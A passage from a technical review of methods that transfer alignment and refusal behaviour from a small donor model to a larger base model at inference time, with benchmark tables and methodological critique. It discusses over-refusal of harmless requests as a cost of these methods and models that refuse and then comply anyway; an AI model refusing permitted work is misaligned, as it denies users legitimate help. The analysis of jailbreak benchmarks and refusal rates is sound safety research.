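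For the wifi request, the base model might give "You" a probability of 25% and spread the rest over many other openings. Since 25% is below the threshold, the small model writes the first word, perhaps "Unfortunately,". The base model's top probability may then stay above the threshold through "I can't help with that" and fall below it again when the reply has to suggest an alternative, so the small model writes another word there. If the base model had given "You" 60% at the start, the system would have kept that word without consulting the small model.

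Fei and colleagues tested three model families on 11 benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, with no worked examples in the prompt. The scores below are average percentages.

| Recipient and donor | Recipient alone | Donor alone | Nudging | Recipient's aligned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b, Llama-2-7b-chat | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2-27b, Gemma-2-2b-it | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
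| OLMo-7b, OLMo-1b-it | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

In most cases the donor wrote only about 10% of the tokens, and it mainly contributed formatting or connecting words such as "Great", "Here" and "1.". The most striking result was on a puzzle that asks for the last letters of several words joined together. Gemma-2-27b alone solved 6.7% of these and its donor alone solved 4.7%, but together they solved 86.0%.

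Some of these gains arise because a base model does badly when the prompt doesn't show what an answer should look like. Gemma-2-27b solved 6.7% of GSM8K problems alone and 74.6% with Nudging. In the weak-to-strong decoding experiments below, the same base model solved 82.6% without a donor because the prompt included four worked examples. The recipient could evidently do the arithmetic already, and the donor's words got it to write out the steps and stop at the right place.

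On 200 problems from each of the same benchmarks, Nudging beat proxy-tuning by 5 to 10 points in every model family. The comparison is a little unfair to proxy-tuning, which needs every token's logit but was given only each model's top 100 tokens.

There is less evidence on safety. Fei and colleagues use "alignment" mainly to mean following instructions. They included the safety prompts from the just-eval-instruct collection, and GPT-4o rated the nudged models' answers as much safer than the base models', but they did not run a benchmark of adversarial requests.

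### Weak-to-strong decoding

Song, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Well Begun is Half Done*, give the donor a continuous stretch of text at the start. The small model drafts an answer of up to 512 tokens. The large base model then reads the draft and computes the probability it would have given each token. At position i, the system takes the geometric mean of the last six of these probabilities:

cᵢ = (Pᵢ₋₅ · Pᵢ₋₄ · … · Pᵢ)^(1/6)

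The system discards the rest of the draft at the first position where cᵢ reaches 0.8, and the base model writes everything from that point on.

Averaging over six tokens prevents a single easy word from triggering the hand-over, and it allows for an occasional improbable token. If five of the six tokens have a probability of 0.95, the remaining one can be as low as about 0.34 and the hand-over still happens. This rule is close to the reverse of Nudging's, which uses the donor when the recipient gives no token a high probability. Weak-to-strong decoding stops using the donor once the recipient gives the donor's text a high probability.

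With the wifi request, the small model might draft "I can't help you get into a network that isn't yours. If you need internet access, there are a few options:" and then a list. The base model would give the first words a low probability, since it might have predicted instructions or another question. Once the list begins, the text is easier to predict, the average passes 0.8, and the base model writes the options itself, with no check on anything it writes from then on.

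The donor, Pilot-3B, is a version of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct that Song and colleagues trained further with DPO. They collected 31,398 prompts, had three instruction-tuned models answer them, and used a reward model to pick a preferred and a rejected answer to each. Most of the prompts were general conversation, and only 2,175, chosen to cover harmlessness, came from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Song and colleagues left out mathematics and programming, and Pilot-3B got worse at both during training.

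The table gives results for two of the three recipients, in percentages.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-70B alone | With Pilot-3B | Gemma-2-27B alone | With Pilot-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness win rate | 47.7 | 98.5 | 38.4 | 98.0 |
| TruthfulQA, overall | 45.9 | 85.4 | 33.4 | 85.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 2.5 | 23.7 | 3.3 | 23.3 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 82.3 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 85.5 |
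| HumanEval (Python functions), solved | 51.8 | 53.1 | 62.8 | 65.9 |

The harmlessness figure is the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the system's answer above a reference answer, not a refusal rate. The gains are large. The strongest rival method, in which a separate model rewrites the base model's answers, reached 87.8% for Llama-3.1-70B. The last two rows suggest that the recipient keeps its general ability.

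It is harder to tell how much of the alignment gain comes from the combination and how much from Pilot-3B. The main comparison doesn't include Pilot-3B on its own. For HH-RLHF and TruthfulQA, the limit for the whole answer was also 512 tokens, so a draft that never triggered the hand-over could fill the entire answer. The three recipients' harmlessness scores started almost ten points apart but all ended between 98.0% and 98.5%, as one would expect if the donor largely determined the final score.

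Raising the hand-over rule's threshold or widening its window makes the donor write more before the base model takes over. Both changes substantially improved AlpacaEval 2 scores but made little difference on GSM8K, where the base model usually took over early. The four worked examples in the GSM8K prompt probably contributed to this, since they give the base model a pattern to follow.

An early hand-over also means the donor's skill contributes little to the answer. On their own, Pilot-3B solves 77.3% of GSM8K problems and the small base model Gemma-2-2B solves 33.6%. When Pilot-3B wrote the openings, Gemma-2-2B solved 39.1%.

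### Weak-to-strong search

The oldest of these methods never puts a donor's words into the answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, let the large model write and use two small models, one tuned and one untuned, to choose among its drafts. The score of a partial answer y′ to the prompt x is

S(y′) = log p_tuned(y′|x) − log p_untuned(y′|x)

This is the implicit reward behind proxy-tuning, summed over the tokens written so far. The search algorithm, chunk-level beam search, has three settings: the number of partial answers to keep (W), the number of continuations to try for each (K), and the length of each continuation in tokens (L).

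1. Start with W copies of the prompt, each followed by an empty answer.
2. For each copy, let the large model sample K continuations of L tokens in the ordinary way.
3. Have both small models read all W × K partial answers, and compute S for each.
4. Keep the W partial answers with the highest scores and discard the others.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every remaining answer is complete, then return the one with the highest score.

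Suppose W and K are both 2. The large model writes four openings to the wifi request, and the small pair gives them these invented scores:

| Opening | S |
|---|---|
| "Most people never change the default, so" | −3 |
| "It depends on the router." | −1 |
| "You could ask your neighbour for" | 2 |
| "Using a network without permission is" | 4 |

The system keeps the last two and has the large model generate two continuations of each. The score covers the whole text so far, so an answer that begins well and then drifts into instructions can still be dropped.

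Scoring unfinished text is useful only if the score predicts how good the finished answer will be. Zhou and colleagues rely on the result from *From r to Q* that the log-ratio reflects expected future reward. The chunk length determines how often the system acts on that prediction. If W is 1 and a chunk is as long as a whole answer, the method becomes best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N complete answers and the system picks one.

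Sampling from the recipient keeps the text fluent, because every word is one the recipient was reasonably likely to write. However, the donor can select a refusal only if the recipient produces one, whereas in the other two methods the donor can write the refusal itself. With 16 openings per search, an opening that the recipient produces 18% of the time will appear at least once in about 96% of searches, while an opening that it produces 1% of the time will appear in only about 15%.

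In their first experiments, Zhou and colleagues used a pair of GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters to steer models as large as Llama-3-8B. The search was the best inference-time method for summarising Reddit posts, and nearly matched direct fine-tuning. For making film reviews more positive, a logit offset with a carefully chosen strength did better where the models' vocabularies were compatible. With 16 continuations per step, keeping one candidate worked best for sentiment and keeping eight worked best for summaries, perhaps because a promising start to a summary can still end in a poor one.

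The later experiments used existing 7B models on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as both opponent and judge. One pair, Zephyr-7b-beta and its untuned version, raised the win rate of Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 34.4% to 37.9% and that of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct from 16.0% to 20.1%. The small models themselves won only about 10% of comparisons, so a weak model can usefully judge text that is better than any it could write.

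Zhou and colleagues chose these recipients because they were already instruction-tuned. The results show that a pair of small models can refine the answers of a model that already follows instructions. They don't establish whether the pair can make a base model decline harmful requests, and none of the three tasks tested safety.

In *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis use a small model to propose text and a reward model to help select it. They aim to approximate the result of applying the same selection to the large model's own samples. They test the method on reasoning benchmarks.

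### What the methods need

| | Nudging | Weak-to-strong decoding | Weak-to-strong search |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the donor does | Writes a word when the recipient is uncertain | Writes the opening | Scores the recipient's drafts |
| Models running | Two | Two | Three |
| Shared vocabulary | No | No | No |
| Needed from the recipient | Its text and the probability of its top token | Its probability for each token of the draft | Its text |
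| Reported cost | About 15% more time with caching, but 7 times the delay in a later test | 0.84 to 1.03 times the usual time per token | W × K candidates at every step |

None of the three methods needs a shared vocabulary, because the models can exchange plain text and each can tokenize it in its own way. Fei and colleagues used Llama-2-7b-chat to nudge Gemma-2-27b and reached 65.3% on GSM8K, compared with 48.5% for the larger Llama-2-70b-chat. An operator could therefore keep an old aligned model and attach it to a newer base model. Nudging Gemma with a donor from its own family gave a higher score on GSM8K, 74.6%, but not on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

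Weak-to-strong search needs the least access to the large model, so it suits closed models best, but it discards most of the text that the large model generates. With W and K both set to 4, the large model generates about 16 times as many tokens as the user receives. It can generate them in parallel, so the delay grows less than the computation. For GPT-3.5, Zhou and colleagues used chunks of 100 tokens because the API had to process the whole text again at every call.

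Estimates of Nudging's speed differ widely. Fei and colleagues measured 87% of the base model's normal throughput when both models stored their earlier computations. Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, ran Nudging through calls to a model server and found that answers took seven times as long as with the base model alone. Discarded tokens probably explain part of the difference. In a similar call-based version by Fei and colleagues, the base model wrote 16 tokens at a time and the system threw away between 48% and 76% of them. Nudging is efficient only if the user can run both models directly.

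### Does a good opening carry the rest of the answer?

Nudging and weak-to-strong decoding both assume that a base model will continue well once its text has started well. Song and colleagues tested this with more than 700 prompts, each paired with a good answer. They kept the first 100 tokens of the good answer and had the base models write nine alternative openings. The good opening ranked somewhere in the middle by the base models' probabilities, but did much better by the reward that the completed answers earned.

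The test is weaker than it looks. The reward model scored whole answers, including the opening that the base model hadn't written, so a good opening would have earned a high score even if the continuation had been mediocre. The same reward model had also picked the preferred answers in the training data from which Song and colleagues drew these prompts.

The second test measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. As the base models were given more of a good answer, their perplexity on the next 50 tokens fell, with the largest drop at the beginning. But the preceding text always came from the good answer, and a model that predicts such an answer well may still go wrong when it has to continue from its own text.

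Nudging provides more direct evidence, because the base model writes most of the answer. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70B base model and Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the donor, and found that most of the interventions came early. After a few words from the donor, the base model was usually confident enough to continue alone. However, a confident continuation can still fail in several ways.

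A base model can become incoherent and start repeating itself, as it did when Liu and colleagues corrected only the first few tokens. Nudging avoids some of this because the donor can supply tokens again later in the response.

The donor's opening words can also lead the base model away from the task. Fei and colleagues asked for a sentence of praise in which every word begins with Y. On its own, Llama-2-70b produced a repetitive list of mostly suitable words. With Nudging, the donor began with a conventional "Of course", and the combined system then produced "You are a helpful assistant", a line copied from the prompt.

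The larger model does not always improve on the donor. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct nudged Llama-3-70B, the pair solved 68.5% of GSM8K problems, while the donor alone solved 73.3%. Fei and colleagues attribute this to the extensive training in mathematics and programming that the Llama 3 instruct models receive after pretraining. Newer small models tend to get a lot of such training, so it may be getting less common to pair a capable base model with a donor that contributes mostly assistant-like behavior.

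Results depend on the choice of donor and are hard to predict. *To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) tested Nudging on nine more recent models. Llama-3.1-8B alone solved 11% of 100 sampled GSM8K problems. It solved 59% with Gemma-3-1B as the donor but only 27% with Qwen3-1.7B. The aligned version of the same Llama model solved 87%. The overlap between the two models' likely tokens did not predict which pairs would work.

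The pairs that did badly were often those in which the donor intervened most. On three of the six benchmarks, scores fell significantly as the donor's share of tokens rose, and pairs with a share above roughly 20% generally did worse. This is probably because an unsuitable word leaves the base model less certain about what follows, which brings in the donor again. Limiting the donor to 15% of the tokens made every tested pair worse, so a high share seems to be a warning sign rather than the cause. An operator can measure the share on a few prompts before running a full evaluation.

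Gan and colleagues' remedy, BlendIn, averages the two models' probabilities at uncertain positions and gives more weight to the more confident model. It improved several model pairs on the small samples, but the gains on the full test sets were between zero and two percentage points. The paper's safety results are difficult to use because Qwen3-1.7B nudging Llama-3.1-8B scores 3% on XSTest in one table and 52% in another, a gap too large for the smaller sample to explain.

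A further problem with specialist recipients is that the donor can keep them from stopping after they answer. In *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, the same three researchers used BlendIn to guide Mathstral-7B, a mathematics model that solves 79.0% of GSM8K problems alone. With Qwen3-8B as the donor, accuracy fell to 27.7%. The reasoning was mostly intact, and 84.8% of the outputs marked wrong contained the right answer. Mathstral would have stopped there, but the donor made it continue, and the scoring program then took a later number as the answer. Llama-3.1-8B interfered with stopping just as often, but accuracy fell only to 76.1%, so the damage depends on what the donor adds after the answer. A person reading the outputs would probably mark more of them correct than the scoring program did.

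The same paper's more important objection for safety is that a specialist model may confidently write harmful text, such as working malicious code or a dangerous drug recommendation. An uncertainty rule will not bring in the donor then, however good the donor is, as in the wifi example with "You" at 60%. In the paper's tests, Nudging lowered the share of insecure code from a programming model only from 18% to 17%. It raised the share of safe responses from a mathematics model from 92% to 95%. A medical model already refused 99% of unsafe requests, so it had almost no room to improve. Gan and colleagues' alternative, which changes the recipient's activations instead of its text, cut the share of insecure code to 14%.

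### When should the donor step in?

Other work from 2026 also intervenes only occasionally, but changes either the trigger or how the method intervenes. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) compared several triggers and found that entropy, which measures how evenly the recipient spreads probability over the candidates, was the most reliable across different alignment goals. Intervening only at early positions was less effective. This supports Nudging's choice of an uncertainty rule over a fixed opening, although here a value model adjusts the recipient's probabilities instead of a donor writing words. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) also uses Nudging's trigger, but revises the text at uncertain positions using a reward model's gradients.

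The donor may be uncertain as well. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, studied a guide with 4 million parameters that accepts or rejects each token a larger model proposes. The guide's entropy was often close to ln 2, the maximum for a choice between two options, so many of its decisions were little better than guesses. Their method, TUSA, multiplies the guide's confidence by a measure of how rare the proposed token is, and uses the guide only when the product is high compared with recent tokens, so a common word like "the" passes without a check.

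TUSA skipped about half of the checks, and judge models generally preferred its answers to those from checking every token. The largest gain on a safety benchmark was 15.6 percentage points (wins minus losses), with Mistral-7B-v0.1. That figure combines a 36.2-point rise in helpfulness with a 5.5-point fall in harmlessness. The same model also became more helpful and less harmless on the other two safety benchmarks, while Llama-3.1-8B became more harmless on all three. So for some recipients, some of the apparent noise from an unsure guide was keeping harmful text out.

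## What if the two models have different vocabularies?

Nudging and weak-to-strong decoding pass plain text between models, so they work even if the models split text into tokens differently. Different vocabularies are a problem for methods that combine the models' output scores, or logits. A model produces one logit for each entry in its own vocabulary, and two vocabularies usually differ in length, order and content. For example, token 509 is "ld" in OLMo2's vocabulary and probably something else in another model's. Adding two lists of logits position by position would add the score for one piece of text to the score for an unrelated piece.

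Matching tokens by spelling solves only part of the problem, because a model's prediction also depends on how its tokeniser split the preceding text. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* gives the example of a prompt ending in "Hello wor". OLMo2-1B gives "ld" a probability of about 0.0005 as the next token, yet after "Hello" alone it gives the single token " world" a probability of 0.03. Its training text always contained " world" as one token, so it never learned to continue " wor" with "ld". The same problem occurs with numbers. According to *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025), Llama 3 will never append a 2 to "111+11=12" once its tokeniser has made "12" a token.

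The byte-level method is one exact solution. It finds every valid token sequence that could spell the text so far, including those whose last token runs past the end of the text. It then groups these sequences by the byte that comes next and adds up the probabilities in each group. Because every model can predict bytes this way, the OLMo2 pair could proxy-tune Llama-3.1-8B. The combination scored 76.6% on GSM8K, compared with 55.3% for Llama alone and 51.9% for the small tuned model. On AlpacaEval 2 it only equalled the small tuned model, at 33.5%, and the experiment didn't measure refusals.

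Predicting one byte at a time is slow. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) instead converts both models to the largest vocabulary they share. Averaging models this way was about as accurate as averaging them byte by byte, and more efficient. *Token-level Ensembling of Models with Different Vocabularies* (2025) lets each model keep its own tokens and requires only that the strings those tokens spell don't contradict each other.

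### A portable correction

In *Cross-model Control*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) match tokens approximately. They train a "delta model" of 15 to 110 million parameters to output a correction directly, so the operator needs one small model instead of a tuned and untuned pair. During training, they add the delta model's logits to the log-probabilities of a frozen Llama-2-7B. The operator can then attach the trained delta model to other large models.

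This relies on fine-tuning affecting different models similarly. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned pairs of models on the same instruction data, the distance between the changes in their scores was 0.66 to 1.05. The distance was 3.4 to 4.8 when one model was fine-tuned on arithmetic problems instead.

Wu and colleagues match each of the recipient's tokens to a delta-model token. They consider only pairs in which one token is a prefix of the other, then choose the match that needs the fewest single-character edits. This pairs "ultimate" with "ultimately", whereas counting edits alone could pair it with "estimate". A delta model trained alongside Llama-2-7B raised Mistral-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval from 6.8% to 33.3%, compared with 30.2% without the prefix rule and 79.9% when Mistral-7B was fine-tuned directly. Wu and colleagues tested instruction following and the forgetting of facts about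 invented authors, but not refusals. Their method can't adjust tokens from languages that the delta model's vocabulary doesn't cover.

### SafeDecoding

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, did work on refusals, but with two models that share a vocabulary. Their donor is a copy of the recipient, which they fine-tuned on the model's own refusals of 36 harmful queries. For each of the first two tokens of an answer, the system finds at least five candidates that rank highly in both models. It scores each candidate x as

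P(x) = p(x) + α(p′(x) − p(x))

where p is the recipient's probability and p′ the donor's. An α between 0 and 1 would give a weighted average. Xu and colleagues set α to 3, which exaggerates the difference between the models. From the third token on, the recipient writes alone.

On Vicuna-7b, an early chat model with weak safety training, this cut the success rate of the GCG attack from 100% to 4% and that of the DeepInception attack from 100% to 0%. Generation took only 7% longer per token. However, in 31 of 250 responses, the combined system first refused and then complied. The success rates come from string matching, which misses such cases. GPT-4's harm ratings are somewhat reassuring, averaging at most 1.44 under each attack on a scale from 1 to 5.

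### How ALIGNBEAM works

ALIGNBEAM applies a similar idea to models from different families. In their main experiments, Chawla and colleagues use Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the donor and give it a two-line safety prompt. The system works as follows:

1. Both models read the request and the answer so far, each in its own tokens.
2. The system takes the donor's 50 most likely next tokens, decodes each one to text, and re-encodes that text with the recipient's tokeniser.
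3. If the text becomes a single recipient token, its score is α times the donor's probability plus (1 − α) times the recipient's. If it becomes several tokens, the system drops it. This happens to about 12% of donor tokens when the models come from different families.
4. The system rescales the scores so that they add up to 1.
5. The three highest-scoring tokens become the first words of three candidate answers, called beams. The system repeats steps 1 to 4 for five more positions, each time extending every beam with its highest-scoring token.
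6. The recipient completes all three beams alone. A judge model rates each answer for harm, and the system returns the one with the lowest rating.

In the conference abstract of *ALIGNBEAM*, the judge chooses a beam before the recipient continues, but in the full paper's algorithm, the recipient completes all three beams before the judge chooses. The timings support the algorithm's order, since completing the beams takes about 69% of the running time.

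Suppose α is 0.5. The donor gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.8 and "Sure" 0.1, while the recipient gives them 0.1 and 0.7. Their scores are

"Sorry": 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45

"Sure": 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.40

If no other token matters, rescaling gives "Sorry" 53% and "Sure" 47%. "Sorry" therefore starts the first beam, even though the recipient rated "Sure" seven times as likely. "Sure" starts another beam, which the judge can reject later.

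A confident recipient can almost rule out a token when the system combines logits, but not when it averages probabilities. If the recipient gave "Sorry" only 0.001 and "Sure" 0.989, averaging the probabilities would still leave "Sorry" at 42%, whereas averaging the two models' logits with the same weights would leave it at 8%. The drawback is that ALIGNBEAM mixes in everything the small donor predicts, including its mistakes, while proxy-tuning subtracts an untuned model to isolate the effect of tuning. The donor's mistakes should have little effect over only six tokens.

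*Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that sampling from averaged probabilities is equivalent to choosing one model at random for each token and sampling from that model alone. With α at 0.5, each model would have an equal chance of being chosen. ALIGNBEAM takes the highest-scoring mixed tokens instead of sampling, so the donor's token is chosen whenever it leads, even narrowly. This may explain why refusals on AdvBench rose from 41.2% at an α of 0.1 to 94.4% at 0.5 and then levelled off.

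The donor also limits which tokens are available, because a token outside its top 50 gets no score, however high a probability the recipient assigns it. Even at an α of 0, the recipient would have to choose its opening words from the donor's list.

### Results on five recipients

Three of the five recipient models specialize in medicine, finance and mathematics, and the other two are general base models. Only Qwen3-8B-Base shares the donor's vocabulary. The figures are the percentages of responses classified as refusals by string matching, without and with ALIGNBEAM.

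| Recipient | AdvBench | HarmBench, direct requests | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedLlama-3-8B | 40.2 → 91.7 | 16.8 → 78.4 | 14.1 → 16.2 |
| Finance-Llama3-8B | 29.6 → 94.8 | 23.4 → 79.6 | 42.7 → 33.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 11.2 → 80.6 | 12.6 → 63.5 | 11.5 → 15.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5 → 94.4 | 15.0 → 79.6 | 13.3 → 19.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 91.9 → 95.8 | 61.7 → 80.8 | 16.1 → 20.9 |
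| Mean | 38.1 → 91.5 | 25.9 → 76.4 | 19.5 → 21.0 |

The method thus makes models refuse openly harmful requests much more often but barely affects disguised ones. With the same 3B donor, it also raised the refusal rate of a much larger recipient, Llama-3.1-70B, from 16.4% to 87.3% on AdvBench.

The gains are smaller when a judge model scores the answers, partly because it counts a base model's incoherent answers as harmless. On average, the share of answers without harmful behaviour rose from 66.5% to 97.2% on AdvBench and from 54.2% to 89.2% on HarmBench's direct requests. Those are gains of 31 and 35 points, compared with 53 and 51 from string matching. Chawla and colleagues call the string-matching gain a lower bound on the true safety gain, but their judge results contradict this.

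The finance model's result on WildJailbreak is worse than the paper suggests. Chawla and colleagues say that fewer refusals were detected because the new ones use wording missing from their list, and that the judge's results confirm the model became safer. But in their full results, the judge's figure also fell, from 43.2% to 41.4%.

String matching can miss most harmless answers with another donor. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was the donor for Llama-3.1-8B, the judge rated 99.6% of AdvBench answers harmless, but only 7.1% contained a listed phrase.

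The best evidence for a specialist model comes from 900 harmful medical requests on topics such as prescription misuse and discriminatory care. ALIGNBEAM raised the share of MedLlama's answers that a judge considered safe from 77.3% to 96.8%.

### The cost in harmless requests and speed

On XSTest, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate rose from 5.6% to 40.0%. Chawla and colleagues treat this as over-refusal, but their percentages cover all 450 prompts. *XSTest* describes 200 of these as deliberately unsafe, so a perfect model would refuse 44.4%. The combined figure can't separate over-refusals from correct refusals. A second run with the same settings gave 24.4% instead of 40.0%. This gap is unexplained, since changing the random seed moved the figure by at most 5.6 points.

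OR-Bench's hard subset is a clearer test of over-refusal because it contains only safe prompts. The refusal rate there rose from 11.0% to 22.3%, and on 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench it rose from 10% to 26%. Chawla and colleagues also describe OR-Bench's toxic prompts as harmless and count refusals of them as over-refusal. But Cui and colleagues put prompts in that set because their moderator models had not judged them safe, so the rise there from 12.3% to 56.8% probably counts in ALIGNBEAM's favour.

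The effect on specialist skills is uncertain. Accuracy fell by only 0.4 points on both GSM8K and a medical test, but Chawla and colleagues measured this in a different configuration, with one beam, no judge and a more permissive prompt for the donor. The medical result is also weak evidence because MedLlama scored 13.1% before the intervention, below the score normally expected from guessing on the multiple-choice exam the paper describes.

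With three beams, the system takes 4.6 to 6.6 times as long as the recipient alone. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average answer took 16.9 seconds instead of 3.3. With a single beam, the system takes roughly twice as long as the recipient alone and keeps about 80% of the safety gain.

ALIGNBEAM can also harm a recipient that already refuses well. Chawla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on wealth-management conversations and then applied the method. The judge's safety score rose from 90.3% to 100% on HarmBench's contextual requests but fell from 81.4% to 62.9% on WildJailbreak, and the combined system refused 53% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests. The method also lowered the original instruct model's WildJailbreak score from 62.2% to 52.0%. An operator should therefore measure a model's existing refusals before adding a donor.

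### Where the refusals come from

Mixing three tokens raises refusals almost as much as mixing twenty. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B with α at 0.85, the refusal rate on AdvBench was 30.4% with three beams and no mixing, 92.7% with three mixed tokens, 93.5% with six and 97.3% with twenty. Going from six to twenty also raised refusals on OR-Bench's hard subset from 22.8% to 32.4%. Correcting only the first few tokens had worked poorly for proxy-tuning, where the base model then had to write a useful answer, but a refusal requires much less of it. If a beam opens with a stock refusal, ALIGNBEAM limits the recipient's continuation to 26 tokens, because base models tend to invent things after refusing.

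Mixing only the first few tokens is not enough for every recipient. With six mixed tokens, DeepSeek-Math began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer anyway, as some models did under SafeDecoding. Chawla and colleagues raised the number to twenty for this model, which made the problem less common but did not eliminate it. They also changed what happens when the recipient's tokeniser splits a donor token. For this pair of models, keeping the first piece instead of dropping the token raised AdvBench refusals from 80.6% to 93.8%.

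The judge contributes little to the refusals. Without it, the refusal rate rose from 94.4% to 97.9% on AdvBench and from 40.0% to 46.4% on XSTest. It seems mainly to prevent some unnecessary refusals.

More surprisingly, even an unaligned donor achieves a lot. Chawla and colleagues kept Llama-3.1-8B as the recipient but replaced the donor with Qwen2.5-3B's base model.

| Benchmark | Recipient alone | Unaligned donor | Aligned donor |
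|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 17.5 | 69.4 | 94.4 |
| HarmBench, direct | 15.0 | 52.1 | 79.6 |
| HarmBench, contextual | 8.1 | 38.7 | 79.0 |

The unaligned donor produced between 43% and 67% of the full gain. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to beam search, but three beams without mixing had reached only 30.4% on AdvBench. The Qwen base model probably has its own tendency to refuse. Qwen3-8B-Base, a later base model from the same developer, refused 91.9% of AdvBench requests with no donor. The safety prompt may also have helped, if the base donor received it. With the aligned donor, removing that prompt lowered refusals on HarmBench's direct requests from 80.2% to 66.5%. So the experiment doesn't show how well ALIGNBEAM would work with a donor that doesn't tend to refuse.

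The donor's size matters too. With Qwen2.5-7B-Base as the recipient, replacing a 7B donor with a 0.5B one lowered refusals on HarmBench's direct requests from 94.6% to 70.7% and raised them on XSTest from 40.0% to 78.9%. The system with the small donor must have refused at least 62% of XSTest's safe prompts, even if it refused every unsafe one. Chawla and colleagues conclude that a donor's calibration matters more than its size, but these two donors differ in both.

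### A fixed opening does as well on harmful requests

The simplest alternative, which needs no donor, is to start the answer with a hand-written refusal, "I cannot comply with that request because", and let the recipient continue. Chawla and colleagues compared this with ALIGNBEAM and with LlamaGuard, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, which can block either the user's prompt or the finished answer. The recipient was Llama-3.1-8B, and the figures are refusal rates in percent.

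| Method | AdvBench | HarmBench, direct | HarmBench, contextual | OR-Bench hard (safe) | JailbreakBench (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient alone | 17.5 | 15.0 | 8.1 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| Fixed opening | 97.7 | 82.0 | 85.5 | 23.7 | 29.0 |
| ALIGNBEAM | 94.4 | 79.6 | 79.0 | 22.3 | 26.0 |
| LlamaGuard on prompts | 99.4 | 98.2 | 95.2 | 34.5 | 38.0 |
| LlamaGuard on answers | 99.4 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 34.6 | 39.0 |

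The fixed opening did slightly better than ALIGNBEAM on all three harmful sets. In the judge's scores, the two tied on HarmBench's direct requests, and the fixed opening led on the other two sets. It was also faster than ALIGNBEAM, taking 2.4 to 3.2 times the recipient's normal time. So for openly harmful requests, the donor's words are no more effective than a sentence written in advance.

The donor should be more useful for deciding when to refuse, and here the comparison is probably unfair to ALIGNBEAM. If a system began every answer with "I cannot comply", string matching would give it a 100% refusal rate, even on harmless requests. The reported 23.7% is therefore possible only if the scoring left out the opening or the system did not always use it. Users would see the whole answer, so the small differences on harmless requests are weak evidence of how the two methods would compare in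 practice.

LlamaGuard is the stronger competitor. Chawla and colleagues say that ALIGNBEAM matches it on harmful requests, but LlamaGuard blocked almost 19 percentage points more of HarmBench's direct requests. It also blocked about 12 points more of the safe prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset. An operator who cares most about stopping harmful answers would choose LlamaGuard, but one whose users often ask innocent questions about drugs or weapons might prefer ALIGNBEAM. Neither is clearly faster. LlamaGuard took 3.9 to 6.0 times as long as normal in the paper's tests, but Chawla and colleagues ran it with three beams, which a filter doesn't need.

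### Is this a loan of safety?

Chawla and colleagues conclude that safety alignment is not intrinsic to a model's weights and can be "loaned" from a separate model. They are right in a narrow sense, because the recipients' weights stay the same, the refusals disappear when the operator removes the donor, and the two models can come from different developers. The results with aligned and unaligned donors also differ by 25 to 40 points on the three benchmarks above, which is evidence that part of the effect comes from the donor's alignment training.

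But "safety" is too broad a word for what the experiments transferred. Chawla and colleagues attribute the weak WildJailbreak results to the short mixed opening, arguing that longer prompts spread the harmful content beyond what the opening can affect. This is hard to accept because both models process the entire prompt before the first word of the answer. DeepSeek-Math gained only 3.5 points with twenty mixed tokens. The donor may fail to detect disguised requests, in which case there is no refusal to transfer. Chawla and colleagues don't report the donor's refusal rate on WildJailbreak on its own, which would help distinguish a weak donor from a weak transfer.

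## Can a model's internal activations be carried into another model?

Logit offsets, donated words and mixed probabilities all act on a model's output, but a donor can also act earlier, on the recipient's activations. An operator can copy activations directly between two fine-tuned versions of one model, because the vectors have the same length and each entry mostly plays the same role in both. Activations from an unrelated model have to be translated first. One model may use vectors of 3,072 numbers and the other vectors of 4,096, and the 500th entry in one has nothing to do with the 500th entry in the other.

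### Copying neurons between versions of one model

Activation patching replaces chosen activations in one run with those from another run or another model. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) used it to find the parts of an aligned model that produce its safe answers. They focused on neurons in the small network at the end of each layer. Each neuron computes a number from a token's current representation, multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the representation. Patching a neuron replaces the number but doesn't change the vector.

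They started with the base models Llama-2-7b, Mistral-7b and Gemma-7b, fine-tuned each on conversations, and then used DPO to train an aligned version on human preferences about harmlessness. They trained only a multiplier for each neuron's activation and left the original weights unchanged, so every neuron kept its role. To rank the neurons, they ran each model on the same texts before and after DPO and computed the root mean square difference in each neuron's activation.

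They then tested the highest-ranked neurons with a procedure they call dynamic activation patching:

1. Run the aligned model on the prompt and the answer so far, and record the activations of the chosen neurons.
2. Run the unaligned model on the same text, but replace its activations for those neurons with the recorded ones. It computes everything else itself.
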